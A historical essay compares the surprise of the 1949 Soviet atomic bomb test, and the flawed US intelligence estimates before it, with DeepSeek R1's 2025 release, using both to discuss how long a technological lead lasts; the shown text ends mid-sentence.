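# The 1949 Soviet bomb test and DeepSeek as surprises about how long a technological lead lasts

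## Two American leads and the events that called them into question

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in northeastern Kazakhstan. Until then the United States, which had dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki four years earlier, had been the only country with such weapons. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model named R1 and announced that it performed about as well as o1, a model from the American company OpenAI. In each case many Americans had thought the rival was further behind.

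The Soviet government kept its test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work, but the secret lasted less than a month. On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch radioactive debris from an explosion in the atmosphere, and after the flight technicians found traces on the filters. The detection system had already produced 111 alerts, all from natural causes such as earthquakes. This time more flights followed, American and British scientists analysed the samples, and on 23 September President Harry Truman told the public that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified records on the episode, notes that American intelligence analysts had named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

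DeepSeek sought attention for its model. In the release notice, DeepSeek (2025) claimed parity with o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning, pointed readers to a technical report on how it had built the model, and let anyone download the model. A week later, on 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, fell 17 percent. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the biggest one-day drop for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*.

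### Lead, lag, monopoly and superiority

A *lead* is how long one country has a capability before a rival gets it. The *lag* is the same interval from the follower's side, and people usually give it in months. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* dates the first American atomic test, at Alamogordo in New Mexico, to 16 July 1945. The Soviet test followed on 29 August 1949, a lag of a little over 49 months.

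*Lead durability* is how long a lead lasts before the rival draws level. For a single fixed achievement, such as a first bomb, the size of the lead, measured in time, equals its durability. The two differ when the leader keeps advancing. If a follower matches every new American AI model six months after its release, the American lead is only six months, but it could be very durable because the follower may never draw level.

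A *monopoly* is sole possession of a capability, and *superiority* is having more or better of what both sides have. The 1949 Soviet test ended the American monopoly on the bomb, but American superiority lasted for decades. The US Department of Energy counts 170 weapons in the American stockpile for 1949 and 299 for 1950. The Soviet Union had used its first bomb in the test. According to the historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, it did not have enough plutonium for a second until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December. The reference table *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* gives the United States 2,422 warheads in 1955 and the Soviet Union 200. The United States still had more in 1975, but the Soviet Union had passed it by the table's next entry, for 1985.

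Counting warheads is a crude way to measure a nuclear lead, because a few bombs that get through can destroy a few cities. Going from no bombs to some may therefore matter more than the ratio suggests. American planners began to write in terms of superiority almost immediately. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's April 1950 review of American strategy, held that only "overwhelming atomic superiority", together with command of the air, might deter the Soviet Union from using its atomic weapons in a war.

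American leaders had not promised the public that the monopoly would last. Truman (1949), in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, recalled that the United States, Britain and Canada had declared in November 1945 that no single nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons. Truman had reason to sound unsurprised, but the declaration had been public for four years. Still, as Holloway writes, Washington had not expected the monopoly to end so quickly.

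### Fissile material, the hard part of a bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. *Fissile material* is material whose nuclei split when slow neutrons hit them. Each split also releases one or more neutrons, which can split other nuclei, and under the right conditions the reaction sustains itself. The two main fissile materials for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The numbers identify isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ only in how many neutrons they contain.

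Neither material is easy to get, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) explains. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A bomb-maker has to enrich the uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, typically to 90 percent or more. Separating the two isotopes is slow and expensive because their chemical and physical properties are so similar.

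Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so engineers make it by exposing uranium to neutrons in a reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium. They then extract the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel. This is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements and react differently, but spent fuel is highly radioactive, so the work requires heavy shielding and remote-controlled equipment. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium, while the Nagasaki bomb and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium.

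Judging by American spending, producing fissile material was most of the work of building a bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that the wartime programme had spent roughly $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Some 80 percent of this went on the plants that produced fissile material, chiefly Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Only 4 percent went on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs and gets most of the attention in histories of them.

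Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Physicists around the world already knew about chain reactions and the basic ideas behind enrichment and reactors before August 1945. The chemistry, metallurgy and plant engineering were much harder to acquire. He gives the example of wartime Germany, where scientists were not too far from understanding the physics, but the country never got close to building a bomb because it never had anything near an industrial programme.

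So a country that starts late but knows the physics will get its bomb about when it has found uranium ore, built the plants and made them work. This makes ore a possible *chokepoint*, meaning a scarce input that the leader tries to deny to the follower.

### Frontier models, training compute and open weights

An AI model such as R1 consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, and a program that uses them to turn a question into an answer. R1 has 671 billion weights, according to Verdict. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are good. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, and models lose that status quickly. In January 2025 o1 was the model to match. By July 2026 the German broadcaster DW, in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), was comparing a new Chinese model, Moonshot AI's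 Kimi K3, with Claude Fable 5 from the American company Anthropic.

*Training compute* is the total amount of calculation used to adjust the weights. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a sense of how much calculation is involved. To build R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, the company had the model write 16 answers to each question and scored each answer with simple rules, such as a check against the known solution. Training then adjusted the weights to make answers that scored above their group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

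Each training step covered 32 questions, with 16 answers to each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. A single answer could be tens of thousands of tokens, or word fragments, long. Over the run, the model's average score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model the company had already trained.

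Calculation on that scale takes large numbers of specialised chips, and many people expected the chips to keep the United States ahead. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the conventional wisdom that American firms had a decisive advantage, partly because they could afford enormous amounts of compute on Nvidia's best chips. President Joe Biden's administration had tried to protect that advantage with *export controls*, rules that forbid the sale of listed goods to a rival or require a licence for it. The controls mainly cover advanced AI chips, which are the chokepoint in AI, and the equipment for making them.

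An *open-weight model*, such as R1, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Companies can put such a model on their own servers and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights and customers pay to use the models. Many writers, including DeepSeek, use "open source" to mean much the same thing as "open-weight", although a developer can publish its weights and still keep its training data private.

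DeepSeek also permitted *distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of another, and published six smaller models it had distilled from R1. A downloaded model still needs chips to run, and CSIS expected the computing needed to answer users' requests to be a bottleneck for Chinese firms even after R1 had cut the cost of training.

### Why the length of a lead matters

A *lead strategy* is a plan whose success depends on one side staying ahead for some period. The simplest kind aims at power. DW reports that Washington regards the lead in frontier AI as critical because it believes whoever controls the most advanced systems is likely to dominate militarily, economically and technologically for years.

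Other lead strategies are about safety. Developers may build systems that they do not yet know how to control, and finding and fixing the faults takes time. A developer with a rival close behind may decide that it cannot spare the time. One with a comfortable lead could slow down to make its systems safe and still be in front. It could also use the lead to act before the rival has the same systems, for instance by strengthening its defences or negotiating terms with the rival.

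How well any of this works depends on the length of the lead, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose the leader plans to pause for nine months while its rival keeps its pace. A leader that starts twelve months ahead will still be three months ahead when the pause ends, but if the lead is only four months, the rival will catch up in the fourth month and move ahead over the next five. Underestimating the lead is also a mistake, because a leader that is twelve months ahead but believes it is only four months ahead will skip a pause it had time to take.

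Holloway writes that the atomic bomb made Americans more willing to take on commitments abroad, above all the commitment to Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The American monopoly on the bomb ended less than five months after the treaty was signed, with the first Soviet test.

The Soviet test in 1949 ended the American monopoly on the bomb. In January 2025 the United States had no monopoly on large language models. Chinese companies were already building them, and some of their models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, were open-weight, as R1 is. R1 changed the estimate of how far ahead the United States was. Atalan concluded for CSIS that the gap between the two countries was "narrower than previously assumed", which implies that the United States still led. It still led in July 2026, when DW put the Chinese lag at a few months.

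## How American officials estimated when the Soviet Union would have the bomb

Between 1945 and 1949, well-informed Americans forecast that the Soviet Union would need anywhere from two to twenty years to build an atomic bomb. Truman thought it would never build one, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*. The forecasts of a decade or more came mainly from General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bombs. The CIA and many of the scientists who had worked for Groves did not share his view.

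*How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Gordin, collects many of the forecasts. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, adds several by scientists, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) gives the British forecast.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time needed | Bomb expected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Committee, Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago | June 1945 | three or four years at most | 1948–49 | Houghton |
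| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | six years | 1951 | Gordin |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 1960–65 | Gordin |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | November 1945 | three years | 1948 | Houghton |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | perhaps two years | 1947 | Gordin |
| Harrison Brown, chemist | early 1946 | perhaps three years | 1949 | Houghton |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | five years | 1951 | Gordin |
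| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | at least four years | 1952 or later | Gordin |
| Leslie Groves | June 1948 | at least a decade from August 1945 | 1955 or later | Houghton |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | two and a half years | January 1951 | Steury |

The test came in August 1949. Gordin writes that even the physicists' low estimates were too long, which is true of Szilard, Bethe and Seitz. But the Franck Committee and Brown had the year right, and Langmuir and Vandenberg expected the bomb too soon. Groves, who had the best claim to know, made the least accurate estimate. A good forecast was available from 1945, but officials had no reliable way to identify it.

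### Groves and the industrialists

Groves's estimates varied. In September 1945, as Gordin recounts, he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems, or seven to ten at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need five to twenty years. In November he told the Senate fifteen to twenty years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy.

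He thought of the bomb as an industrial problem, with some reason, since the plants had taken most of the Manhattan Project's money, so he asked industrialists. In May 1945 he telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, the chemical company that had built the plutonium works at Hanford. DuPont had also built an ammonia plant in Moscow, and Read recalled that the workers there "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". Read thought the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like Hanford, even with the exact plans.

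On 1 June four executives gave their views to the Interim Committee, which was advising the government on postwar atomic policy. Houghton gives their figures:

- Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, said that Hanford had taken the company 27 months. The Soviets would need at least four or five years, assuming they had the basic plans.
- George Bucher of Westinghouse spoke about electromagnetic separation, one way of enriching uranium. With captured German technicians, the Soviets might have a pilot plant in nine months and a fully working one in no less than three years.
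- James Rafferty of Union Carbide spoke about gas diffusion, another way of enriching uranium. He said ten years without American knowledge, but as few as three if the Soviets obtained the secrets through espionage.
- James White of Tennessee Eastman gave no figure. He doubted that the Soviets could make equipment precise enough.

Houghton writes that Groves grew more confident with each witness. The figures do not obviously support his confidence. A country needs only one of these routes to fissile material, so the quickest matters more than the slowest. The executives estimated that a country with American plans would need three to five years for the plant, and only Rafferty's estimate for a country with no help reached ten. Groves knew more than almost anyone about Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, but according to Gordin he seems to have left it out of his estimates.

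In June 1948 Groves went further, writing in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not build a bomb in under a decade even if the United States had sent them the complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. He wrote that the blueprints for Oak Ridge alone would weigh more than 230 tons, and he expected Soviet scientists to waste a couple of years searching them for a trap. Houghton calls this mirror-imaging because Groves assumed the Soviets would have to do everything the way the Americans had.

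The scientists who gave low estimates were mostly thinking about Soviet physicists, many of whom they had known in European laboratories before the war. They also saw that a country building the bomb second would have an advantage. In September 1945, 300 scientists at Los Alamos signed a memorandum warning against judging anyone else's progress by the American experience. The Americans had started without knowing whether a bomb would work, but after Hiroshima everyone knew that it did, and another country could skip much of the experimenting.

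Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to predict that the Soviet bomb would take longer. Groves knew, as most forecasters did not, that he had cornered nearly all the known uranium. This information was relevant, but it made his forecast worse because he treated the known uranium as if it were all the uranium that existed.

Institutional interests also pushed estimates both earlier and later. The Air Force, which would carry the bombs in a nuclear war, favoured early dates, while the Navy, perhaps afraid of becoming obsolete, favoured late ones. *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon*, a Marginal Revolution blog post on Gordin's book, reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, expected a Soviet bomb in the mid- to late 1950s, and that the Air Force was the only institution to get it right. If the Air Force was right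 partly because an early date suited it, its accuracy is weak evidence that its method was sound.

### The official estimates, 1946 to 1949

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for producing the government's best judgment. On 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of a paper on Soviet weapons in general, it made its first estimate, that the Soviet Union would have a bomb at some time between 1950 and 1953. ORE warned that any such estimate was "at best educated guesswork". In the spring of 1947, it took in the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence staff, who were scientists and engineers.

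On 1 June 1947 these analysts gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb. On 15 December they doubted that the Soviets could produce one before 1953 and were almost certain that they could not do so before 1951. They declined to name a probable date.

The next revision came in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent to Truman on 6 July. The analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. They also wrote that nothing received since December required a change in the argument, although the previous estimate had put the earliest date in 1951 and given no probable date. The State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over the American programme,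 agreed with the estimate.

By then, according to Houghton, the estimates formally came from an interagency committee under a CIA chairman, though Steury still attributes them to ORE. The estimates changed little between editions. Those of January 1949, July 1949 and 24 August 1949, five days before the test, all repeated the dates mid-1950 and mid-1953.

Steury concludes that the projections became "more precise but less accurate". The first estimate gave a range of 1950 to 1953, which began about four months after the test, and the analysts did not say which part of the range they favoured. By July 1948 they had chosen the far end as the most probable date, almost four years after the test. Their earliest date had hardly changed since 1946, except when it briefly moved to 1951.

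At a congressional hearing on 17 October 1949, Burr recounts, Hillenkoetter argued that the estimate had been out by only a few months. He was measuring from the earliest possible date, and even that was about ten months after the test. Senator Brien McMahon then read out the most probable date, and Senator Eugene Milliken called it a "very bad mis-estimate". The senators had the stronger argument, because telling the president that a date is remotely possible does not tell him to expect a bomb by then.

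### The American timetable

ORE had no agents inside the Soviet programme, and by March 1948 CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. So the analysts compared the Soviet programme with the American one, the only completed bomb programme they knew, and estimated how far along the Soviets were.

The June 1947 estimate illustrates the method. The analysts believed that the Soviets had made only enough uranium metal for a very small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The Americans tested their first bomb 957 days later, on 16 July 1945. Counting 957 days from 1 June 1947 gives 13 January 1950, which matches the analysts' lower limit.

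The first Soviet reactor had in fact started on Christmas Day 1946, according to *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir by Lowenhaupt, one of the CIA scientists who worked on the estimates. Adding 957 days to that date gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the test.

A match that close must be partly luck, but it suggests that the American timetable was not the main error in the June 1947 estimate. The analysts had the right interval but dated its start about five months too late.

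Steury objects that the American timetable left out what a follower gains from published information, espionage, captured German scientists and knowing that a bomb can be made. That seems right as a criticism of how the analysts labelled the result. They described a Soviet programme moving at the American pace as the worst case, but it might reasonably have been the middle case for a country that already knew a bomb could work.

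The timetable also misled them about reactors. The kind of reactor the Soviets needed requires a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei. The two practical choices were very pure graphite and heavy water, water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. In a covering note to the July 1949 estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that there was now definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have enough for a bomb before mid-1951. Arneson had not heard even "low grade rumors" of suitable graphite, though he did not rule it out.

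The Soviet reactor used graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, had told Stalin as early as 1946 that it would, because graphite was quicker. The Americans had a clue to this in the Soviet demand for extremely pure materials for making uranium metal, since a heavy-water reactor tolerates far more impurity than a graphite one. Lowenhaupt finds it odd that nobody drew the conclusion. He supposes that the analysts assumed the Soviets might use very pure uranium in both kinds of reactor, as the United States did once it had learned to make it.

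The American timetable implied a Soviet bomb in early 1950. The analysts then added more than three years, mostly because of uranium, to reach mid-1953, their most probable date.

### Uranium as the chokepoint

On 13 June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to take control of uranium supplies around the world, at first to keep ore from Germany. After the war Groves used it to supply the American programme and keep uranium from the Soviet one. Gordin writes that the Trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo.

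Known deposits understated how much uranium there was, because hardly anyone had looked for it before the war, when it was useful mainly as a yellow pigment. Most people thought it was rare, but governments found that it was reasonably plentiful once they started searching.

ORE took its figures for Soviet ore from prewar geological surveys, which showed no high-grade ore. Steury defines high-grade ore as containing 50 percent uranium or more. The Soviets did have to work with poorer ore, often as little as 1 or 2 percent uranium. This was a handicap, but poor ore can still yield uranium if a government will pay to process enough of it. By 1946 the Soviets were already mining usable deposits that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. The analysts did know that the Soviets were prospecting, because a returning German physicist had reported that the former director of a Czechoslovak uranium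 mine was looking for ore near Tashkent.

Export controls were the other half of the plan. From April 1946 the United States restricted sales of any equipment that might help produce uranium. According to Lowenhaupt, this stopped an order for vacuum pumps that the Soviet trading organisation in New York had just placed. In 1947 the American command in Germany also halted shipments of pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone.

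Lowenhaupt supported the controls but could not say how much they had slowed the Soviet programme, if at all. He was sure that they had forced Soviet industry to start making more of these goods itself. The estimators were less cautious in March 1948, when they judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory and experimental equipment. Steury says this conclusion rested heavily on the assumption that the controls were working. He thinks this faith in commercial isolation probably explains why the expected date slipped to 1953.

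The analysts did have one report that favoured a late date. In July 1948 they told Truman that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress the previous summer. But the same memorandum weakened the case that uranium was the limiting factor, because the analysts had talked to geologists, read further and concluded that their figures for Soviet reserves were too low. They raised their estimate of Soviet bombs by 1955 to at most 20 if the first came in 1953 and at most 50 if it came in 1950, but did not change their estimated dates for the first bomb.

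A shortage of ore limits how many bombs a country can build more than it limits when the country can build its first. If the analysts had accepted this consistently, they could have raised their estimate of Soviet ore reserves without changing the date, but the reserves would not have been a good reason for a late date. If scarce ore was instead delaying the first bomb, the higher estimate should have made the date earlier. In both cases the analysts needed a new argument for mid-1953, and the memorandum did not contain one.

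### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence against the uranium figures came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant told the Americans in Berlin that it had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. Calcium can strip the other elements from uranium compounds, leaving the uranium metal used in reactors. By mid-January 1947 Western intelligence had learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled to a very high purity.

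American firms made three to five tons of metallic calcium a year for uses outside the atomic programme, so the Soviet requirement of 30 tons a month was at least seventy times as large. This comparison slightly overstates how unusual the amount was, because the American atomic programme normally used magnesium for the same job. But during the war Bitterfeld had made only about five tons a month of fairly pure calcium, for radio tubes, and nobody could find an ordinary industrial use for 30 tons a month of the distilled metal.

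Good evidence confirmed that the calcium was for the Soviet atomic program. The Soviet specifications for it set strict limits on elements such as boron, which absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. A source with access to the plant's records supplied papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a German team was making uranium metal. An American laboratory tested samples of the calcium and found it adequate for atomic work.

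American officials could also use calcium to estimate uranium production. Engineers at Bitterfeld had drawn up plans for similar plants inside the Soviet Union, which would supply about 25 tons of distilled calcium a month, enough to make 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal. Steury writes that Bitterfeld was shipping the 30 tons and that the Soviets could have been producing the 60 tons. Lowenhaupt, his source, describes the 30 tons as a requirement and the 60 tons as the capacity of the planned plants. So the calcium was evidence of the size of the programme the Soviets intended, but only weak evidence of how much uranium they already had.

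In the June 1947 estimate, the analysts inferred from the calcium that the Soviets were apparently building two reactors to make plutonium, with a combined power of 500 megawatts. They then compared this with the Soviet uranium supply, which they estimated at 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. At 60 tons of metal a month, the supply would run out in less than four years.

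The Soviets appeared to be planning a programme that needed more uranium than the surveys showed they had. Either the surveys were too low, or the Soviets could not supply the programme. The analysts chose the second explanation. They wrote that a project of this size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves" and concluded that the programme was not going well.

The choice is understandable. The reserve figures came from published geology, while the calcium estimate was inferred from what defectors said and from plans that might come to nothing, and countries do sometimes build plants they cannot supply. But the choice assumed that Soviet planners knew less about Soviet ore than American analysts had learned from prewar surveys. Lowenhaupt later wrote that it occurred to nobody at the time that the Soviets might be planning "in the light of full engineering information".

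Even the low figures did not rule out an early bomb. By 1949 the analysts assumed that two reactors of this size would need 200 tons of uranium to start and about 500 tons a year to run. At those rates, the stock and reserves of June 1947 would have lasted nearly five years, which was plenty of time to make one bomb, though a poor basis for a large arsenal.

Two years later, in mid-1949, the evidence from calcium and ore still conflicted. The analysts estimated that the Soviets had stockpiled 680 tons of distilled calcium, easily enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The ore estimate was lower, at 850 tons probable and 1,320 tons possible. This time the analysts lowered their estimate of the programme's size to match the ore, and assumed one 250-megawatt reactor where the calcium had suggested two. The State Department note on the July 1949 estimate still put the total uranium that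 the Soviets would have by 1957 at about 2,500 tons, roughly what the analysts had credited them with in June 1947.

According to Lowenhaupt, the Americans learned in 1956 that the first production reactor had been smaller than expected, at 100 megawatts, and that others had followed, bringing the total to perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s. The estimates based on calcium had overstated the programme's initial size and, if anything, understated its later growth.

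### Why the estimates failed

Lowenhaupt calls the mistake hubris. That word fits the choice of June 1947 well, but it does not explain why the same people were so thorough in other ways. They collected samples, shipping lists and wartime aerial photographs of Bitterfeld, and tried to learn everything they could from them.

Steury offers another explanation, that most of the analysts were scientists and may have been uncomfortable with the softer information from spies and defectors. He finds it incredible that ORE paid so little attention to Bitterfeld. That overstates the neglect, since the estimates included the calcium from 1947, but whenever it disagreed with the geology, the analysts went with the geology. Willard Machle, who ran scientific intelligence at the CIA, complained on 29 September 1949 of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He meant that estimates of Soviet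 uranium rested entirely on geological reasoning from prewar data.

The subject was also a low priority. ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and Steury finds that none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Its analysts were concerned with the Berlin blockade and a possible communist election victory in Italy. Houghton puts more weight on how atomic intelligence was organised. During the war Groves had controlled all of it and had correctly established that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Afterwards the government split this work among separate offices, which did not cooperate. The Atomic Energy Commission formed its own intelligence division and withheld information from the CIA even when the CIA asked for it.

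On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, ORE issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. By then, nearly all the experts studying the debris had been convinced for six days that it came from one.

Houghton's deeper explanation is American contempt for Soviet science. Herbert York, a physicist who spent much of his career in government, recalled a joke at the time that nobody need fear Soviet agents smuggling in atomic bombs in suitcases, because the Soviets had not yet perfected the suitcase. More respectable forms of this contempt were common. The persecution of Soviet geneticists persuaded many Americans that a dictatorship could not do good science. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, argued in a 1949 book that the Soviet system was badly suited to pioneering work, and that the American lead would probably last some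 years, "perhaps quite a few".

The comparison with Germany makes Houghton's case persuasive. Americans admired German science, feared a German bomb and spent heavily to find out about it, but they thought little of Soviet science and let their atomic intelligence run down. This convincingly explains why the government did not look harder, and it fits Groves and Truman well, but it fits the estimates themselves less well. In June 1947 the analysts were willing to suppose that the Soviets could move as fast as the Manhattan Project, which is not a contemptuous assumption, but they would not suppose that the Soviets had found more uranium.

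Gordin asks whether anyone could have made a better forecast, and he is doubtful. The forecasters were studying a single adversary and a technology they already understood, which is about as easy as technological forecasting gets. Yet they disagreed about what made the bomb hard to build. Physicists thought it was the physics, while engineers like Groves thought it was the industry required. In Gordin's view, Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down, including the shortage of uranium. He went wrong because he expected the Soviet economy to operate normally, when Stalin could force it to put the bomb ahead of everything else. The physicists came closer on the date, but they left out most of the difficulties the Soviets faced.

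Forecasters were also vague about what "having the bomb" meant. It could be knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device or holding a stockpile. This ambiguity let people honestly repeat the same estimate for years. Gordin observes that "five years" at first meant five years from 1945 but came to mean five years from whenever the speaker was talking. In mid-1948, for example, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, which was still five years away.

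Anyone in Washington who predicted August 1949 would probably have done so by luck, because they had no way to learn that a reactor had started in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946. But the analysts could have made a better estimate than mid-1953 without that date. They had the evidence about calcium, they had admitted that the reserves were too low, and they had a calculation from June 1947 that put a bomb as early as January 1950. In the estimates they sent to Truman, they could have kept 1950 as a serious possibility instead of calling it remote.

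## How the Soviet Union built a bomb in four years, and what the test changed

The test of August 1949 came later than the Soviet government had planned. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the programme, first gave 1947 as the date for a bomb, as Holloway recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*. A decree of February 1948 moved the deadline for a plutonium bomb to 1 March 1949, according to Shamberg (2001) in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*. The programme missed that deadline by six months.

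Four years was still fast for a country that had lost some 26 million people and much of its industry in the war. Historians have estimated how much time the Soviets saved through espionage, captured uranium and other help. These savings can't simply be added together, because the Soviets worked on ore, plutonium and bomb design at the same time, and the test had to wait for whichever was finished last.

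### The order of August 1945

In October 1941 the Soviet government received the MAUD report from its spies. In it, British scientists concluded that a bomb was possible and would take two or three years to build. The government did not act on the report because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, but in April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory still had only 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for about 400 more people.

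The bombing of Hiroshima changed Stalin's priorities. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, he signed a decree creating a Special Committee under Beria and a new agency to run the mines, plants and laboratories. Other departments had no right to interfere with the agency or even to ask what it was doing. Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like," according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article on Holloway's history of the programme.

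By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project. Holloway's breakdown, based on official figures, is about 200,000 people mining uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 in construction and about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the plants. Tens of thousands of the builders were prisoners, and the engineers had reason to fear prison too. When the uranium enrichment plant ran into trouble, Beria gave its staff three months to fix it and told them to "prepare rusks", meaning get ready for prison.

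None of these historians estimates how much time the order saved. That would be hard to do, since without the order there was no industrial programme to speed up. But in the almost four years between the arrival of the MAUD report and the order, the stolen information led to only one small laboratory.

### Finding uranium

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get uranium. Kurchatov needed about 50 tons for F-1, his experimental reactor. The mines in Central Asia had no roads, and workers brought the ore down from the Pamir Mountains on donkeys and sometimes camels.

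The first large stock of uranium came from Germany. A Soviet team that included Yulii Khariton, later the chief designer of the bomb, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town called Neustadt. The Americans had already taken 1,000 tons from an area that was about to become part of the Soviet zone. Khariton reported Kurchatov's view that the find had saved a year in building F-1, and *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), by the philosopher Toby Ord, repeats the figure.

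The F-1 reactor started on Christmas Day 1946, but saving a year on it did not necessarily bring the bomb forward by a year. Engineers had begun designing the much larger production reactor in March 1946, and by the end of 1947 the mines had supplied more than 300 tons of uranium. But the engineers used F-1 to settle the size and operation of the production reactor, so a long delay to F-1 would probably have delayed the production reactor too.

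The Soviets had to dig a lot of poor ore to get their uranium. According to Shamberg's figures, the Central Asian plants processed 176,600 tons of ore in 1947 to get 66 tons of uranium, less than 400 grams per ton of ore. In 1949 they processed 407,500 tons of ore and got 200 tons of uranium.

Eastern Europe supplied much more. The old Jáchymov mine in Czechoslovakia did not look very promising, but in 1946 the Soviets learned of very large deposits across the border in Germany's Erzgebirge mountains. Deliveries from East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland rose from 60 tons of uranium in 1946 to 979 in 1949, and made up about 80 percent of the Soviet supply from 1947 to 1949. If the 1949 deliveries were spread evenly through the year, the mines had supplied a total of about 1,500 tons by mid-year, more than the 1,320 tons that American analysts then thought possible.

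Scholars disagree about whether this shows that uranium is a useful chokepoint. Gordin, in a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, called uranium the bottleneck of the Soviet project and recommended controlling it to stop other countries from building bombs. The physicist Frank von Hippel, reviewing Gordin's book in American Scientist (2010), called that a mistake because uranium is everywhere, even in seawater. Ord takes a position between them, arguing that extracted uranium was scarce at the time but that low-grade ore is too abundant for anyone to control the supply in the long run. His view fits the Soviet case best. If 100 tons of hidden oxide saved a year, the American effort to deny the Soviets uranium could have delayed them by about a year at the start, but by 1949 it was having very little effect.

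### Why plutonium set the date

The Soviets pursued both routes to a bomb, enriching uranium and making plutonium. Enrichment gave them more trouble. They chose gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through filters with millions of tiny pores that the lighter uranium-235 passes through faster. The first plant reached only 75 percent uranium-235, while the bomb needed 94, and the programme had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway thinks the first Soviet bomb would have used uranium if the enriched material had been ready sooner.

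So the first bomb depended on plutonium. The designers had solved their problems by January 1949, seven months before the test, and spent those months on trials of the parts. What they did not have was the plutonium to put inside. Shamberg gives the dates:

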